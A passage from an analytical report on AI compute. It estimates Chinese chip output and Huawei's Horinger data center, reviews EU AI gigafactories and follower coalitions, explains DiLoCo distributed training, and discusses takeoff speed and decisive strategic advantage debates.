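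The processors are another constraint. Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia is moving to. A larger chip could compensate, but it is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

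Epoch AI projects that if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times that much memory would raise the share to only about 11%. In Epoch AI's very optimistic case for 2030, China's HBM production grows eighteenfold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

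H100e figures may understate how useful Ascend chips are for inference, since memory speed often limits how fast a model produces text. The chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028 would equal 3.2% of Nvidia's output by memory speed, about three times Huawei's share by arithmetic speed. Huawei also connects far more chips in one fast network than Nvidia does. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI thinks Ascend chips probably perform worse in practice than H100e figures suggest.

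Training large models on Chinese chips seems to be getting easier. DeepSeek gave up trying to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

Huawei has no large surplus of unsold chips to draw on in an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that have placed orders. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

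### Imports and chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. In 2023 it extended the rules to the H800, the chip DeepSeek later used to serve R1. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. McGuire opposed the decision, arguing that the controls were causing Huawei to fall further behind.

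An H200 has about as much computing power as an H100 and more memory. A million H200s would therefore add more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026. But by June 2026 Nvidia had not begun shipping them to China, which Bloomberg took as a sign that Beijing was more confident of replacing them with Chinese chips. Nvidia's chief executive said its share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Imports would be the fastest way for China to add computing power if both governments allowed them, but Washington would be least likely to allow them during a takeoff.

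Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. SemiAnalysis reports that ByteDance, which created TikTok, is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. Their largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, may reach the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 625,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip.

These chips help ByteDance compete now, but Beijing can't count on them in a confrontation. It can't requisition an American company's chips in another country, and the American government could tell Oracle to stop serving ByteDance.

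### Huawei's data center at Horinger

One of China's largest AI data centers is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it had 81,000 H100 equivalents of computing power in November 2026, about 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2. They searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

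Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. They calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the power available for computers. Blurred fan blades and water vapor suggested which buildings were operating. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

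This method can't show how many racks are full or what the chips are used for, so the 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), land clearing at the site began in October 2023, and the first building was working 20 months later, in June 2025. Two more buildings were operating by August 2026, and a fourth should bring the site to 104,000 H100 equivalents by the end of December. The next building is not due until early 2028.

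Epoch AI puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion. If the government spent its whole 2 trillion yuan at the same cost per chip, it would get

($295 billion ÷ $6.4 billion) × 81,000 ≈ 3.7 million H100e.

Huawei would need about four years to make that many chips at its 2026 rate, and private companies also want them. More money would therefore do little to speed up the program unless chip production also grew.

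### What China could mobilize

The figures below overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Source of compute | Approximate size (H100e) | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI capacity in the official count, June 2026 | 2.2 million | Many owners, who are already using much of it |
| Capacity on the monitoring platform, August 2026 | 1.45 million | No authority yet to assign work |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.88 million | Arrives over the year, mostly for existing customers |
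| ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle | 0.6 million | Outside Chinese control |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 0.08 million | A single site with a mix of users |

The easiest chips to mobilize would be idle ones. The government think tank CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use varied widely among AI data centers, and that underuse was a particular problem at those built by local governments or state investment companies. But 邵 (2026) reports in *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* that one center serving industry and research was running at nearly 100% of capacity.

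Schaefer cites another CAICT figure, a cloud utilization rate of about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. The rate reflects how many organizations run their own servers when they could use a cloud company's, so it doesn't mean that 72% of Chinese chips are idle. Running separate servers leaves the country's scarce chips spread over many small sites.

If a quarter of the monitored capacity were idle and usable, a dispatcher would gain about 360,000 H100e, more than four times the capacity of Horinger. Small sites would suit inference better than training. CAICT says training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, but centers with a few hundred PFLOPS can run such a model. A center with 200 H100e could run 25 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy, and a thousand such centers could run 25,000 copies.

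### The merger in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a much more drastic form of pooling in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In mid-2026, China's leader decides the country is losing the AI race and begins to nationalize AI research. Companies immediately start sharing information. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and share their methods, data and compute. The government builds them a huge data center beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Nearly half of China's AI compute soon works for the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to the new site.

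The scenario gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute, which was a good estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had put China at about 15% of the combined performance of the supercomputers it tracked, and Epoch AI's later count gave China about 10% of AI compute installed since 2022.

The political prediction has not come true so far. In December 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were still competing, and Huawei was still selling chips to several of them. The national network connects data centers without merging the companies that own them. But going further has some support. In 2024 Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and government adviser, complained that competition among a hundred models had spread compute too thinly. Zhang wanted the state to organize teams as it had for China's first nuclear weapons and satellite.

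If the government did what *AI 2027* describes, half of the official total for June 2026 would give it 1.1 million H100e, about as much as Colossus 2 alone and less than OpenAI was using six months earlier. Taking 80% of Huawei's 2026 output would add 0.7 million over the year. OpenAI would gain about 3.5 million in 2026 if its compute tripled along with its spending.

So a merger would create a serious follower, with more than ten times the compute of Horinger, but it would not close the gap. This fits the scenario, in which the merged Chinese project still trails and China steals the weights of a leading American model. In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a contributor to the scenario's compute forecast wrote that the forecast included domestic production, smuggling and legal imports, and still had China significantly behind in 2027.

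China seems much further from having a single site as large as the one in the scenario. The next building at Horinger should hold about 76,000 new Ascend chips, but even with it the campus would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

### What state direction can speed up

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes how building more power capacity could help China narrow the gap with the United States. Chinese computing centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 19 gigawatts. China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity that year. If those panels average an eighth of their maximum output, they supply about 39 gigawatts, twice what the computing centers used. However, data centers also need power at night.

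Cheap power partly makes up for inefficient chips. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, roughly twice as much as Colossus 1. At that rate, another million H100e would take 2.1 gigawatts, which China could supply far more easily than the chips.

The evidence on construction is less impressive. The authorities can clear land easily, and satellite images show that villages at Horinger were demolished to make room for data centers. But buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation. By comparison, xAI had its first 100,000 chips running four months after it began equipping an old factory. Chip shortages may partly explain this, since there is no hurry to finish a building without chips to put in it.

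The government's authority over Chinese companies would probably matter more in an emergency. The government could order China Mobile and China Telecom to give their chips to one project, and it could put strong pressure on Alibaba or Tencent. But those companies would have to stop serving customers, much as American car makers had to stop making cars during World War II.

Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers makes pooling harder. Nine types of Chinese AI chip, including designs from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a government security review in May 2026. This makes China less dependent on any one supplier, but a developer that has tuned its model for Huawei's Ascend chips can't immediately use a data center full of Biren chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei have worked on a system that combines different chips, but developers still have to adapt each model.

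State direction also caused some of the waste that the network is now meant to fix. By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centers, often to meet official targets and without checking local demand. The head of the National Data Administration warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction.

MERICS doubted that competing companies would share resources or help smaller ones. A company that gives up chips may lose customers to the one that receives them. The companies also compete for components. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as Alibaba, Baidu and others make more chips of their own.

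State support could matter more over a longer period. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If China does build these machines, the *AI 2027* contributor gave it "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030.

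## Proposals to pool computing power among follower states and firms

The four developers ranked behind OpenAI in December 2025 together used about 4.4 million H100e, 2.5 times OpenAI's total. These four companies, or a group of allied countries, would have to agree to pool their computing power, whereas Beijing could order Chinese companies to do so.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, almost any two of the four had more compute than OpenAI. The exception was Meta and SpaceXAI, the two smallest, whose combined 1.61 million H100e fell about 8% short. But these sums treat every chip as available and equally useful. The formula for the capacity behind an open-weight model therefore needs one more term, *e*, the fraction of their single-cluster work that pooled chips can do. If follower *i* commits a share *a*ᵢ of its *C*ᵢ chips, the pool is worth

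*P* = *e* × (*a*₁*C*₁ + *a*₂*C*₂ + *a*₃*C*₃ + …).

Each of the four would have to commit 40% of its chips to match OpenAI's whole fleet if *e* is 1, or 50% if *e* is 0.8. Matching only the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and training would take 20% or 25%. So the pool could be useful even if every member kept most of its chips for its own customers.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

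European governments already buy and share supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). This EU body also oversees 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and startups access to chips and technical help. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 30,324 GPUs in its systems in January, with another 27,104 on the way. Some are older than the H100, so the total is at most about 57,000 H100e, less than a tenth of what SpaceXAI was using.

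The next step is up to seven much larger "gigafactories". EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) gave preliminary requirements for each site:

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
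| EU money for the expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

All seven together would open with at least 220,000 H100e, less than Colossus 1 has. They would expand to at least 600,000, about what SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. Bidders can offer more chips than the minimum.

Member states have to match the EU's money, which brings the public total to up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Most of the public money is uncertain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion, and the other €4 billion of its share depends on a budget that governments have not yet adopted. The public money buys computing time once a site is running and doesn't pay for construction, so private companies have to finance the chips first.

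The companies would also make most of the decisions. Each site has a coordinator under European control, and a board of Commission and national representatives can block changes of ownership or purpose and risky foreign customers. Public money covers at most about a third of the cost of the computing equipment. If governments received a third of the computing time in return, they would control about 200,000 H100e after the expansion, spread over seven sites.

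The program has moved slowly. The Commission adopted its plan in April 2025, and companies soon showed interest. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The formal call for bids came out only on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12. In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 because it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, since bidders often wait until the last days. In November the Commission postponed the deadline for the medium sites again, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more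 time to get the money through their national budgets.

EuroHPC JU expects winners in early 2027 and operations within 18 months, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If construction takes the full 18 months, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the plan. xAI needed nine months to install 200,000 chips. If OpenAI's compute triples in both 2026 and 2027, it will have about 15.7 million H100e before the first gigafactory opens, about 70 times the opening minimum for all seven gigafactories.

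### A CERN for AI and a coalition of middle powers

The Commission has likened its gigafactories to a "CERN for AI", but the phrase usually refers to something more centralized. The member states of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. A similar institution for AI would own its chips, employ its own researchers and train its own models, whereas the gigafactories will sell computing time to whoever needs it.

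One laboratory could put all its chips in one place and would not need to negotiate with seven groups of companies, but it would probably take even longer to set up. Physicists proposed CERN in 1949, governments signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started in 1957. An AI laboratory could buy its main equipment instead of inventing it, but governments would still have to agree on a site, a budget and who may use the models. Expanding an existing body is faster, though EuroHPC JU also needed a new EU regulation, in force since January 2026, before it could support gigafactories.

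A wider coalition could include countries outside Europe. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the AI compute installed since 2022. That share of the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 is 2.2 to 2.9 million, or 1.2 to 1.7 times OpenAI's total.

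The coalition could use much less than the total, because American cloud companies own many of the chips in other countries. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at only 5%, or 0.6 to 0.8 million H100e by the same calculation. That figure counts chips by location rather than ownership. If coalition governments could direct a third of the chips outside the United States and China, they would have 0.7 to 1 million H100e, about as much as Meta's lab has.

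The gigafactory rules could provide a starting point. Companies can join a bid if they come from an OECD country, such as Japan, South Korea or Canada, or from a country that has signed certain technology agreements with the EU. But the sites must be in the EU and under European leadership, so a Japanese or Korean government would have little say in how they were used. A coalition of equals would need new rules for dividing computing time and for deciding when to act together. To decide when to act, it could use the trigger that Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed for Europe.

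### Why scattered chips are worth less for training

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different examples with its own copy of the model. Before the next step, the groups average the changes they calculated for the weights, so they exchange about as many numbers as the model has weights. This exchange takes little time inside a data center, but between data centers it can take far longer than the computation.

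A model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits per number, has to send 1,600 gigabits per exchange. Over a connection of 5 gigabits a second, that takes 320 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 97% of their time waiting.

DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains alone for *H* steps, often dozens or hundreds. It then works out how far its weights have moved. With *M* sites, the average movement is

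Δ = (1/*M*) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_*M*)],

where θ₁ is the first site's new set of weights, and so on. A second optimization step uses Δ to update the shared model. It also takes account of the direction of earlier updates, which works much better than simply adopting the average. Every site then starts again from the result.

If each step takes *s* seconds and each exchange takes *c* seconds, the chips spend a share *Hs*/(*Hs* + *c*) of their time training. For the 100-billion-weight model:

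| How often sites exchange updates | Time between exchanges | Time per exchange | Share of time spent training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step, 16 bits per number | 10 seconds | 320 seconds | 3% |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 1,000 seconds | 320 seconds | 76% |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 1,000 seconds | 80 seconds | 93% |

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, uses 4 bits per number and sends the model in pieces while training continues, which removes most of the remaining wait.

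The savings come with some loss of quality, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and their average is not quite what joint training would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the method's central limitation, though it also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training.

### The largest demonstrations

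Until 2026, DiLoCo made fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes most of this waiting. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, allows a short grace period for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can rejoin later.

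Training a model with 5 billion weights across eight groups of chips used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training, and the model averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training. The method also matched ordinary training at 9 billion weights. In another test, half of the groups used a different type of Google chip, and the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. No group sat idle, and the model did about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the others. This is encouraging for a coalition whose members own different hardware, although all the chips in the test were Google's.

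The same researchers simulated borrowing chips for part of a training run. When they quadrupled the number of groups for half of the computation, training finished in 62% of the usual time with no clear loss in quality. Members of a coalition could therefore lend chips overnight. The paper's results for millions of chips are also simulated, and its real experiments used thousands.

Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. This is one of the largest published runs of its kind. Earlier projects had reached 10 billion weights, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). But DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, so the method may not work as well for a leading model. Every site also needs enough chips to hold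 a complete copy of the model, which rules out many small data centers.

Better connections would help even without DiLoCo. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of optical fiber. One wavelength of light carried about 52 billion 16-bit numbers a second, so the 100-billion-weight model could exchange a full update in about two seconds. At 5 bits per number, the exchange would take about 0.6 seconds. A fiber can also carry many wavelengths. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, using its own fast network.

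Rich countries can therefore fix slow links with money and some advance notice. The gigafactory rules already require very fast fiber between the parts of any site that spans several countries. A coalition formed in a hurry would have to use existing connections, and its software would have to work the first time. In Reddy's simulation, rare errors in a few critical bits ruined a training run that tolerated far more errors elsewhere.

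### Why inference is easier to spread

Copies of a finished model don't have to exchange data with each other, so slow connections between sites don't reduce their output. For inference, *e* in the formula above can therefore be close to 1 if the software suits each type of chip.

Much AI research is also easy to divide. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other developers show a similar pattern. Each site in a pool could run its own experiments and share the results. Epoch AI also estimates that a million H100e could support dozens of training runs as large as GPT-4's at once, so one expanded gigafactory could support several. Followers would need to combine chips across sites only to train a model too large for any single site.

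### Why members might not contribute

If a coalition restrains the leader, every follower benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Suppose ten countries could each contribute €5 billion. Each contribution raises the chance of success by five percentage points, and success is worth €60 billion to each country. A country that contributes has an expected gain of 5% of €60 billion, or €3 billion, which is less than its contribution. The same contribution gives the ten countries together an expected gain of €30 billion. Each country therefore does better by not contributing, even though all ten would be better off if everyone contributed.

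The gigafactory program avoids this problem by letting each government pledge money for a site on its own territory. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, the pledge lapses if no site there is selected. The government may support a site elsewhere but doesn't have to. Eighteen governments have signed the joint purchasing agreement, which suggests that the approach attracts members. The drawback is that Europe gets up to seven separate sites instead of a single site that could have held 600,000 H100e.

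Members would also have to trust each other with the model's weights. Under DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, and spreading inference across many sites also requires a copy at each one. A member that left the coalition could keep the model, and outsiders could try to steal it from the site with the weakest security. Companies already accept some of this risk. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude in its competitors' data centers, but it gets chips in return. A government asked to host a rival's model, or to hand over its own, might get much less.

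Competition law is a further problem for companies. Agreements among competitors to share costs and coordinate research can be legal, but EU rules automatically exempt joint research only if the partners' combined market share is 25% or less. Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI would probably exceed that in some markets. They would then have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, and could face large fines if they were wrong. Governments can make exceptions. For example, the US Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they join a government-approved voluntary agreement. All four companies are American, so the coalition would need the US government's support.

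### Depending on the leader's country

The gigafactories will mostly run on American chips (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). In return, the preliminary contract terms require operators to comply with any American restrictions on how they use the chips. If the leader were an American company, the US government could forbid the coalition from using the chips to compete with it.

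A cutoff would affect some members of a coalition much sooner than others. A country that rents from an American cloud company could lose its capacity in a day, while one that owns its chips could keep running them, at least until they needed repairs or new software, but could not expand. Segal notes that technology companies could also decide on their own to cut off weaker states, for instance in a dispute over taxes. Europe could retaliate by withholding ASML's lithography machines, but this would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips, and Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main levers give it only limited influence.

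American companies may also take up much of the new capacity. In March 2026, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC JU to exclude any bidding group dominated by a non-European cloud company. The tender requires a European coordinator but lets large foreign cloud companies sign up as anchor customers and run their share of a site independently. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the customers most able to fill a gigafactory are the companies Europe wants to depend on less. Chips contracted to these customers would add little to a European reserve unless the contract let governments take them back in an emergency.

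### Would a crisis change this?

The best argument for optimism is that these obstacles are mostly political, and frightened governments remove political obstacles quickly. American rubber companies shared their patents after Japan cut off natural rubber. The European Commission began buying COVID-19 vaccines for all member states in June 2020 and signed its first contract in August, and vaccinations started in December. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that insecurity is already pushing governments to spend more on their own AI, which could make the industry more multipolar. It also thinks smaller countries would gain if investors lost enthusiasm for the most expensive models and competition shifted to cheap models and widespread use.

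Fear would probably not be enough. The vaccine makers had factories in Europe and wanted to sell, but Europe was late delivering artillery shells to Ukraine, despite its fear, because it was short of explosives and machinery. A coalition in an AI crisis would probably be short of chips in the same way. Within weeks it could pool the chips it had, mainly for inference, but new ones would depend on suppliers under American influence. Chatham House also expects the industry to become more fragmented as well as more multipolar. If countries each build a national system with different chips and software, they will have more compute to pool, but it will be harder to combine.

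A crisis would also give the leader a reason to break up the coalition. Great powers have usually preferred arming themselves to relying on allies, and a large follower could get a better offer from the leader than from the other followers. If Google DeepMind had joined OpenAI at the end of 2025, the two would have had 3.3 million H100 equivalents, compared with 2.8 million for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together.

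## Whether followers could mobilize before AI progress outruns them

A follower, alone or in a coalition, has to finish mobilizing before takeoff makes the leader's advantage too large to contest. Renting chips takes weeks, while building a data center usually takes more than a year. Whether either is fast enough depends on the speed of takeoff, which researchers have argued about for more than a decade.

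The usual name for this danger, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Everyone else then depends on the leader's restraint, even if it never uses the advantage. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) points out that the leader might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

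### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a follower start with equal weights. The leader has enough chips to use its models for AI research, which then runs at four times normal speed. The follower needs six months to get the chips and staff to do the same, and continues at normal speed until then. If a month of progress is what a developer achieved in a month before AI sped up the work, then after six months the leader has made 24 months of progress and the follower six, a gap of 18 months. If the follower needs only one month to mobilize, the gap is three months.

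In general, if the leader's research runs at *m* times normal speed and the follower needs *T* months, then

gap = (*m* − 1) × *T*.

This example assumes that a lead of 24 months of normal progress is decisive, though nobody knows the real figure, and it surely differs between, say, cyberattacks and conventional war. If the leader advances at four times normal speed, the gap grows by three months every month, so takeoff time is eight months. A follower would have to mobilize within those eight months to be in time.

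A real follower would also have some chips from the start. If a follower with a fraction *c* of the leader's compute gets the same fraction of the leader's extra speed, its research runs at 1 + 3*c* times normal speed, and the gap after *T* months is 3 × (1 − *c*) × *T*.

| Follower's compute while it mobilizes | Research speed | Gap after one month | Gap after six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
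| None to spare for automated research | 1× | 3 | 18 |
| A quarter of the leader's | 1.75× | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| Half of the leader's | 2.5× | 1.5 | 9 |
| Equal to the leader's | 4× | 0 | 0 |

Having half the leader's compute at the start therefore helps as much as halving the mobilization time. SpaceXAI had about 35% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, which would leave it about 12 months behind after six months. The proportional rule probably slightly overstates how far followers fall behind, because a developer with few chips will run its most promising experiments first.

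When the follower has matched the leader's compute, its research also runs at four times normal speed. If it had no compute to spare while mobilizing, it is still 18 months of normal progress behind, but it can now make that much progress in four and a half months. Much of the debate about takeoff depends on whether a lead should be measured by the amount of progress or by the time that progress takes.

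### Gradual takeoff and the 2019 argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build that version first. It would already transform the economy and give its owners nearly the same military capabilities as the full system. Rivals would also have strong AI by then, so nobody would go straight from an ordinary world to dominance.

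Christiano proposed calling a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy normally grows. His main opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected a much more sudden change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

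In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who later led the work on *AI 2027*, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He argued that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years, and technology companies sometimes have leads that long.

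Kokotajlo argued that a project can pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, if it keeps its discoveries secret while everyone else publishes theirs. This was a reply to the usual objection that no single project can innovate that fast. Suppose the leader makes ten discoveries a month and everyone else makes 90. The leader can use all 100 and the others only 90, so it pulls ahead while doing a tenth of the work.

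Kokotajlo later decided that this argument had a serious flaw, because he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. In the 2021 review he compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If most of the acceleration comes from public discoveries, which speed up both projects equally, the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

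The correction improves the outlook only for followers that have mobilized. In the worked example, the follower's lag shrinks to four and a half months only after it has the chips to match the leader's speed. Until then, the leader gains on both measures. It is also unclear whether a short lag is safe. A commenter on the review asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. He still thought one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

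Christiano's own objection was that a project that refuses to sell its inventions earns less than its competitors, so it can buy less compute and falls behind. But a company can sell access to a model without revealing how it built the model. Anthropic earns most of its revenue this way, so the need for money doesn't force a leader to share its methods. Christiano did accept that a major country, as opposed to a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

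### Leaks and copying at human speed

Followers have usually caught up partly through leaks, spying, hiring and taking apart the leader's products. Kokotajlo's most important claim is that these methods would not speed up along with AI research. People would still change jobs, recruit informants and talk to journalists at the usual rate. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but did not make its first bomb until four years after the United States.

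Suppose a follower gets a full copy of the leader's work once a year. If the leader's research runs at normal speed, the follower is never more than 12 months of progress behind. If the research runs at four times that speed and leaks stay annual, the gap reaches 48 months of normal-speed progress just before each new leak. Each leak therefore loses much more of its value before the next one, even though the leader's security hasn't improved.

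Kokotajlo was not very confident about this, since AI could make spying easier as well as harder. Current security may also be worse than his argument assumes. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies had said to him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. Even without a steady flow of leaks, a follower that stole the latest weights once during takeoff would briefly close the whole gap in models, although it would still need enough chips to use them.

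In a later debate about whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Kokotajlo extended the claim to physical products. If the leading country's technology advanced at 100 times normal speed, German engineers who took apart its new robots would need months to copy them, and by then the robots would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would do the sensitive research and few humans would know anything worth stealing.

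Critics replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, because a copier can also use AI and has the product to start from. Kokotajlo agreed, provided the follower's AI is about as good as the leader's, but he expected it to be months behind. In the *AI 2027* timeline, when the leader's research is running 100 times faster than normal, the AI of a project six months behind doesn't yet match the best human researchers. How fast a follower can copy therefore depends on how good its AI is and how many instances it can run, so it depends on mobilization.

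A country behind in AI may have other ways to slow the leader down. ASML could refuse a poor offer for its lithography machines and wait six months to deal with the second-best developer. Governments could tax factories that the leader builds on their territory. If software progress slows after a few months while factories take years to build, followers would get equally good AI in time to compete for most of the new industry. Kokotajlo thought a leader with superhuman AI could probably get around a company like ASML, for example by hiring away its suppliers. But he also said the leading country would need a head start of months or years, and that the others must not attack or blockade it. He conceded that the United States would catch up quickly if Israel led with 5% of the world's compute and the American share were more than ten times as large.

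The history of battleships supports that concession. Britain's *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but Germany already had big shipyards and commissioned its first comparable ship three years later. This limited Britain's advantage from the new design. Countries without such shipyards had to buy dreadnoughts abroad.

### Can research speed up without more chips?

The worked example assumed that the leader's research runs at four times normal speed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, asked whether AI could cause such an acceleration by improving its own software on existing hardware. Better algorithms make better AI researchers, which then find even better ones. Each discovery is harder than the last, but Eth and Davidson found the feedback could be strong enough to outweigh this.

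Training a new model takes months, and testing ideas often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. Both could slow the acceleration of AI progress, but neither seems certain to stop it, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for training runs and experiments. A developer can then do the same work faster on the same chips.

Sceptics think compute would still limit progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections. Economists express it with a production function for research output *R*, which depends on compute *K* and research labor *L*, whether human or AI:

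*R* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ determines how well labor can replace compute. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Below 1, they are complements, and researchers without chips soon have nothing useful to do. If compute stays at its starting level, the results differ enormously:

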